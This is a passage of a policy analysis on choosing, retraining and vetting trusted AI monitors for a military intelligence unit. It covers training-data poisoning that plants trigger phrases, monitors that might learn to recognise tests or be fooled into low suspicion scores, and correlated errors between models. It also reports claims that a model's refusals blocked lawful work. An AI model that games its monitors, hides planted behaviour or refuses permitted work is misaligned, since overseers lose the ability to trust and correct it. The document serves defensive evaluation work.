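An outsider can also change a model by getting documents into its training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents meant to make each model write gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise. The attack worked at every size with 250 documents but not with 100. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

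The number of planted documents mattered much more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8B Llama model, which learned to comply with harmful requests that contained a certain phrase. A unit therefore can't count on a large archive to dilute a few bad documents. Intelligence archives are also unusual in that they include text from the people the unit is watching, such as intercepted messages and foreign press reports.

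The figure of 250 applies to one kind of behaviour in models that the researchers trained from scratch, so it isn't a safety limit. They didn't test whether planted documents could make a monitor give low suspicion scores. Further training on clean data gradually weakened one of the planted behaviours, but the speed depended on how the researchers had introduced it.

Planted behaviour is a problem for both grounds of trust. The monitor behaves normally without the trigger phrase, so testers who don't know the phrase would probably find nothing wrong. The monitor's weakness doesn't rule out planted behaviour either. A model that schemes by itself has to work out when someone is testing it, but even a monitor that fails every test of deceptive skill could react to a planted phrase.

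### Knowledge without general ability

The best argument for fine-tuning is that it can add knowledge without making the monitor much more capable in general. SALUTE's military scores rose considerably, while its average on the general tests that Park and colleagues gave both the base model and the final one fell slightly, from 64.0 to 63.4. EdgeRunner AI, the company behind the other military model, reported that its model's general ability also stayed roughly level.

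If this holds for monitors, a retrained one could learn what a bomber looks like on radar and still be bad at scheming. Other changes to a model can reduce its abilities. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) found that making a military model refuse fewer requests also made it somewhat less accurate on other tasks.

But stable general scores are weak evidence of honesty. Five of the six general tests that Park and colleagues used cover school science, mathematics, specialist knowledge and following instructions. A model can do well on all five and still lie when it has a reason to, because the tests don't give it one. The sixth, TruthfulQA, checks whether a model repeats common false beliefs, such as myths about health. This is closer to a test of honesty, but a model could reject every myth on it and still approve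 a false report about an airfield.

Experiments confirm that one test can't replace another. Schreiber and Goldstein found 15 cases in which training on insecure code made a model less truthful or more misaligned, but only five in which it did both. Two 8B Llama models became less truthful without becoming consistently malicious, so this can happen in models the size of a monitor. Wang and colleagues describe a model that learned to cheat on programming problems. It showed no misbehaviour on their main test but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

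Domain knowledge could also make it easier for the monitor to deceive, even if its general ability doesn't change. If the training files include the unit's procedures for testing monitors, the monitor may learn to recognize a test. Operators should leave those procedures out and repeat their tests of deceptive skill with military material, because a model that can't keep up a lie about a chess game might be able to keep up one about an air-defence radar after training on thousands of reports.

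### Secrets in the weights

The benefit of training a monitor on classified files is hard to separate from the risk that prompts could extract secrets from it. For the monitor to use the fact that fuel trucks stood by the north shelter before three launches, training must have stored that fact in its weights in some form, and a prompt could then extract it.

A monitor could reveal a fact without stating it. Davidson and colleagues found that models learned to recognize a true statement before they could produce it, and a monitor's job is to judge statements. A low suspicion score for a claim about an agent could confirm that the claim is true.

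The operators would therefore have to treat the weights as at least as secret as the most sensitive file in the training data. FitzGerald and colleagues argue that even a military model trained only on public data needs strong protection. But training on classified data restricts access much further, to people with the right clearance and a need to know.

The more classified data the monitor is fine-tuned on, the fewer people can check whether it is still trustworthy. Many of the people who are best at finding hidden behaviour in AI models work at universities and companies, and most of them presumably can't read the unit's files.

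Fine-tuning also makes mistakes harder to undo. If an agency withdraws a report, as MI6 did with one on Iraq, the operators can delete it from a file library within minutes. But if a monitor was trained on the report, they can't reliably remove what it learned, so they may have to go back to an earlier version and train again without the report.

One solution is to train the monitor in two stages. The unit first trains it on public manuals and commercial radar images, and outside experts test the result. The unit then trains a small set of extra weights on classified data and keeps them in a secure facility. Cleared testers still have to check the combined model, but they start from a version that many others have examined. Names of agents and current operations should stay out of both stages, because retrieval can supply them when needed. Some secrets are harder to leave out. Radar images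 from a military satellite, for example, could reveal how much detail its sensor can detect, but they may be the images the monitor most needs to learn from.

### Accepting a retrained monitor

The unit should treat a retrained monitor as a new model and decide again whether to trust it. Based on the findings above, a reasonable procedure would have six steps.

1. **Freeze the old version.** The operators save the weights, instructions and software settings of the monitor they already trust, so they can compare the new one with it and return to it if necessary. They also save several versions during training, in case an early one has learned enough.
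2. **Set the tests aside.** Before training starts, they choose the test reports and make sure that neither these reports nor close copies of them enter the training data.
3. **Repeat the honesty tests on both versions.** The new version should run exactly as it will in daily use, with the same instructions, compression, file library and detectors.
4. **Plant false reports for each kind of data.** The operators compare how many the two versions catch among radar images, photographs, intercepts and text reports.
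5. **Bring in independent testers with clearance.** They should not belong to the team that trained the monitor or the company that supplies the monitored model.
6. **Run both versions side by side.** For a few weeks the old version still decides which reports analysts review, while the new one scores the same reports. Analysts spend a few of their daily reviews on reports where the two scores differ most.

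Retraining may raise or lower all of the monitor's scores, so before comparing versions on the planted reports, the operators should set each version's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate on good reports. Otherwise a version that simply flagged more reports, good and planted alike, would appear to have improved.

They also need enough planted reports. Suppose the old version catches 45 out of 100 false radar reports and the new one catches 35. Two equally good monitors would differ by at least that much about 15% of the time, so the unit couldn't be confident that the new one was worse. With 400 false reports for each version and the same catch rates, that probability would fall below 1%. Each kind of data needs its own set of this size, because a gain on radar images could hide a loss on intercepts.

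The honesty tests have a similar limit. If a monitor behaves dishonestly with probability p in each of n independent tests, the chance of seeing no dishonesty is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 1,000, this chance is 5% when p is about 0.3%. A monitor that passes all 1,000 tests could therefore still be dishonest 0.3% of the time, which would mean 30 dishonest scores a day for an organization that produces 10,000 reports a day. This estimate assumes that the tests resemble daily use. If a planted phrase triggers the dishonesty and never appears in the tests, running more tests of the same kind won't reveal it.

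The independent testers can partly make up for this by looking inside the model. Wang and colleagues found an internal warning sign that appeared before any misbehaviour. Their method requires access to the weights, which the unit would have for an open-weight monitor. They developed it on GPT-4o for a kind of misbehaviour they already knew about, so it may not work as well on a small military model or for a different flaw.

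To measure how good the testers are, another team could give them several copies of the monitor, one of which has a deliberate flaw. If they can't find the flawed copy, their approval of the real monitor is weak evidence that it has no flaw.

The unit can accept the new version for some kinds of data and reject it for others. If it passes on radar images but does worse than the frozen version on intercepts, the operators can use it for radar reports and keep the frozen version for the rest.

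## Where monitor models should come from

The intelligence unit also has to choose which model to train and test as the monitor. It has five options: a smaller model from the company that built the monitored model, a model from a rival company, an open-weight model that the government fine-tunes, a model that the government builds from scratch, or a model from an ally. The choice affects how often the monitor and the monitored model make the same mistake, whether the monitor contains hidden behaviour, how much it knows about military data, who holds its weights, and how easily the unit could lose it.

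### When both models make the same mistake

Suppose the monitored model misjudges 5% of radar images and the monitor misjudges 20%. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%, of the images. But two models often have correlated errors, meaning that they tend to go wrong on the same cases. The general formula is:

P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1−e₁)e₂(1−e₂))

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent. With these error rates, ρ can't exceed 0.46, which it reaches when the monitor is wrong every time the monitored model is.

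| ρ | Both wrong | Share of the monitored model's errors that the monitor repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 20% |
| 0.07 | 1.6% | 32% |
| 0.3 | 3.6% | 72% |
| 0.42 | 4.7% | 93% |

Operators who tested the monitor by itself would find the same 20% error rate in every row, but the share of the monitored model's errors that the monitor could catch falls from 80% in the first row to 7% in the last.

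The values 0.07 and 0.42 are measurements from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models pick the better of two answers and counted how often they picked the wrong one together. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models, so changing company made almost no difference. The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was 0.07. However, the small models were wrong about a third of the time, mostly on cases that the leading models got right, so this low correlation is less useful for trusted monitoring than it sounds.

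Other evidence suggests that models from the same developer are somewhat more likely to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer. Among 349 open-weight models, this happened 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random choices. Sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture added about 8. In a second set of 71 models, sharing a developer added only 2 points, while raising either model's accuracy by one standard deviation added more than 5.

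A monitor may also be too generous to a model that resembles it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models as judges of other models' answers, without giving them an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model ten times its size 67%, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions. The bias tended to be larger in smaller judges, which is a concern for a small monitor from the same family as the model it monitors.

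Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike. Those models are old now, but Hossain and colleagues found strong overlap among much newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

### A different maker or a more skilled monitor

A weak model's mistakes can differ from the monitored model's simply because the weak model makes so many, so having the least similar mistakes does not by itself make a model the best monitor.

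The measurements by Hossain and colleagues allow a rough comparison of two candidate monitors. Suppose the monitored model is a leading model with an 8% error rate, and the monitor flags every case where it would have chosen the other answer. One candidate is a small open-weight model with a 34% error rate and a ρ of 0.07. The other is a leading model from another company, with an 8% error rate and a ρ of 0.56, the average for GPT, Claude and Grok. The last column uses the bell-curve formula from the earlier sections.

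| Monitor | Errors it catches | Correct answers it flags | Catch rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight model | 55% | 33% | 4% |
| Leading model from another company | 40% | 4% | 22% |

The small model catches more errors, but it also rejects a third of the correct answers. With a tight review budget, the more skilled monitor would catch about five times as many errors, even though it makes far more of the same errors as the monitored model.

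The unit can't use a leading model as its trusted monitor because it can't rule out that the model would deceive it. But it can apply the same reasoning to models weak enough to trust, and choose the one that does best on the unit's own radar images and intercepts. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) tested groups of trusted monitors directly and also concluded that skill matters more than lineage.

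Combining several monitors is a poor substitute for a skilled one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Hossain and colleagues calculated that their ten small judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts the equivalent figure for nine judges at about two.

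All of these figures measure honest errors. The case for choosing a monitor from a different company than the monitored model's is stronger for deliberate misreporting. If a company's training methods gave the monitored model a hidden flaw, a smaller model from the same company might have it too, and a test of radar skill wouldn't reveal it. So when two candidates are about equally skilled, the unit should choose the one from a different company.

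### The five sources compared

The table gives a rough judgment of each source. The entries are inferences from the evidence above and in earlier sections, not measurements.

| Source | Errors shared with the monitored model | Hidden behaviour | Military skill | Who holds the weights | Main threat to supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same developer, smaller model | Probably the most | Both models may have the same flaw | Good general ability, little specialized knowledge | Usually the developer | One dispute removes both models |
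| Rival developer | Perhaps slightly fewer | Less likely to be the same flaw | Much the same | Usually the rival | A separate dispute with the rival |
| Open-weight model tuned by government | Depends on the base | The base may contain some, but testers can inspect the weights | Probably the best after tuning | The government | A ban on the base model's developer |
| Built by government from scratch | Possibly the fewest | The government chooses all the data but still has to check it | Probably the weakest | The government | Loss of funding or staff |
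| Ally | Depends on the base | Depends on the ally's checks | Varies | The ally, or both governments | A political dispute |

A smaller model from the same developer is the easiest to install, since the developer already has an agreement and software running on the network. But developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, which can spread a hidden trait. The developer would also be supplying the check on its own product.

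A rival company's model avoids the conflict of interest, but it may not be very different from the original. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. If the rival doesn't share the weights, the unit may be unable to freeze a version of the model or inspect its internals for warning signs.

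With an open-weight model, the unit can do both and also train the model on its own radar images. But an enemy can download the same base model and search for wording that lowers its suspicion scores. Keeping the tuned weights secret makes this harder but doesn't prevent it, because an attack that works on the base model may also work on the tuned version.

A model that a government builds from scratch for safety may not differ much from a commercial one. By a common rule of thumb, an 8-billion-parameter model needs at least 160 billion tokens of training text. SALUTE's corpus of military documents has 107 million. The government would have to get nearly all the rest from the public web, as commercial developers do. The monitor would probably also be less skilled, which the comparison above suggests is a serious drawback. A government could more realistically build a narrow tool from scratch,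 such as a classifier for radar pulses.

For most units, the best starting point is therefore probably an open-weight model from a different developer, which the government then tunes and keeps.

### Chinese base models and allied developers

SALUTE shows that a model's nationality can be hard to assign. Park and colleagues trained it in South Korea on US military documents, with most of the funding from a Korean defence company, but the base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, came from the Chinese company Alibaba. A buyer who checked only who trained it last would record it as South Korean.

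The choice of base model matters because planted behaviour could survive later training. This possibility is a reason to test a Chinese base model thoroughly, but it isn't evidence that Qwen contains planted behaviour. The same concern applies to any base model whose training data the buyer can't examine.

Avoiding a Chinese base model might reduce performance only slightly. Park and colleagues also tested ordinary models of about the same size that hadn't received their military training. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions each model got right and its score out of 100 on the open-ended ones.

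| Model | Developer | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | Mistral, France | 77.8 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba, China | 77.3 | 55.2 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | IBM, US | 71.6 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta, US | 70.2 | 49.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Allen Institute for AI, US | 63.0 | 60.8 |

The French model did about as well as Qwen, even though a larger Qwen model had written the multiple-choice questions, which may have favoured its own family. These scores don't show which model would learn the most from military training, because Park and colleagues trained only Qwen. A US or European unit could repeat their training on Ministral or Granite to find out. It would have to train its own model anyway, since Park and colleagues plan to release SALUTE for research only, not for real operations.

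Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* compares two US procurement laws that let the Pentagon exclude a supplier as a supply-chain risk. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may compromise a national security system. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is broader, covering sabotage, unwanted functions, data theft and other manipulation by "any person". The Pentagon could try to use either against a Chinese developer.

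Running a downloaded copy on an isolated network might not remove the legal risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court accepted that the way a company trained its model could make it a risk under the second law, even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. The same reasoning could apply to a downloaded Qwen model. Other rules may restrict Chinese technology more directly, so the unit should get legal advice before it spends months training a Chinese model.

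### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

In February 2026, the only model available in the military's classified systems was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*. A senior official conceded that replacing it would be massively disruptive.

The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic later said in a court filing that it had agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under both laws.

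The Pentagon argued that it couldn't rely on a supplier that might block a lawful operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), it presented evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and warned that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. He accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but objects to one that takes the business and keeps control over lawful military uses.

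Anthropic replied that Congress had written the broader law to deal with hostile foreign actors, not American companies in a contract dispute. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice the law requires and that the designation was retaliation for the company's public statements about AI safety.

Each side has won once. On 27 August a federal judge in the Northern District of California struck down the designation made under the narrower law and found that it violated the First Amendment. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim". On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation made under the broader law, two to one. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing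 the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as requiring malicious intent.

The second ruling keeps the exclusion in force for defence contracts. Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged it to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

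Meanwhile the Pentagon moved to other models. Emil Michael, its research and engineering chief, told reporters on 10 September that the transition was about 90% complete and on track to finish by the end of the month. He said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute.

If the unit had been using a smaller Claude to monitor Claude, it would have had to replace both at once. Holding the weights wouldn't have helped, because the customer had banned the model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government won even after dropping its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model. A similar dispute could arise with another company. OpenAI's contracts, for example, also restrict what the military may do with its models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads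 OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The unit should therefore keep a second monitor in reserve that is built on another developer's base model and has already passed the acceptance tests. The unit also has to repeat some of those tests whenever the monitored model changes, even if the monitor stays the same. A monitor that caught half of Claude's false radar reports might catch far fewer of ChatGPT's, because the two models may make different mistakes and write about them differently.

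### What a provenance record should hold

A provenance record documents who built a model, from what base and data, who changed it and who has held its weights. SALUTE is a useful example because Park and colleagues published so many details of its training. A record for a monitor should contain at least:

- The exact version of the base model, its developer and its licence. For SALUTE this is Qwen3-8B-Base from Alibaba. If that base has an earlier ancestor, the record should name it too.
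- The source and date of all training data, including which models wrote, rated or filtered any of it. SALUTE's record, for example, would have to show that Qwen3-30B wrote the deliberately flawed answers for its preference training.
- Every retraining, in order, with the data, the settings and the people who ran it. SALUTE would need four entries here. Compression belongs here as well, since it can greatly reduce a small model's performance.
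- A signed hash of every saved version and every dataset.
- Everyone who has held the weights or had permission to change them, with dates.

A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. If someone changes a single weight, the hash changes completely. The person responsible for a version signs its hash with a secret digital key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The unit's software should recalculate the hash each time it loads the monitor and refuse to run a version that doesn't match. Each entry should also include the hash of the previous version, so testers can trace the monitor back to its base.

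A signed hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since it was signed, so a model with behaviour planted before then can still have a valid signature. The signer should be someone who can't alter the weights. Otherwise, one person could change the monitor and approve the change.

The record is most useful when something goes wrong. If researchers discover a trigger phrase in a base model, the unit can look up that same day which monitors were built on that model. If an agency withdraws a batch of intelligence reports, the unit can check which monitor versions were trained on them.

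Commercial developers rarely publish everything they trained on, so part of the record will often be blank. The unit can partly make up for this by testing for shared errors. It could give the monitored model and the monitor the same 1,000 radar images with known answers. If their error rates were 5% and 20%, both models would be wrong on about 10 images if their errors were independent, and on about 36 if their errors had a correlation (ρ) of 0.3. A difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance, so the unit would have reason to suspect an overlap even if neither developer had disclosed a connection.
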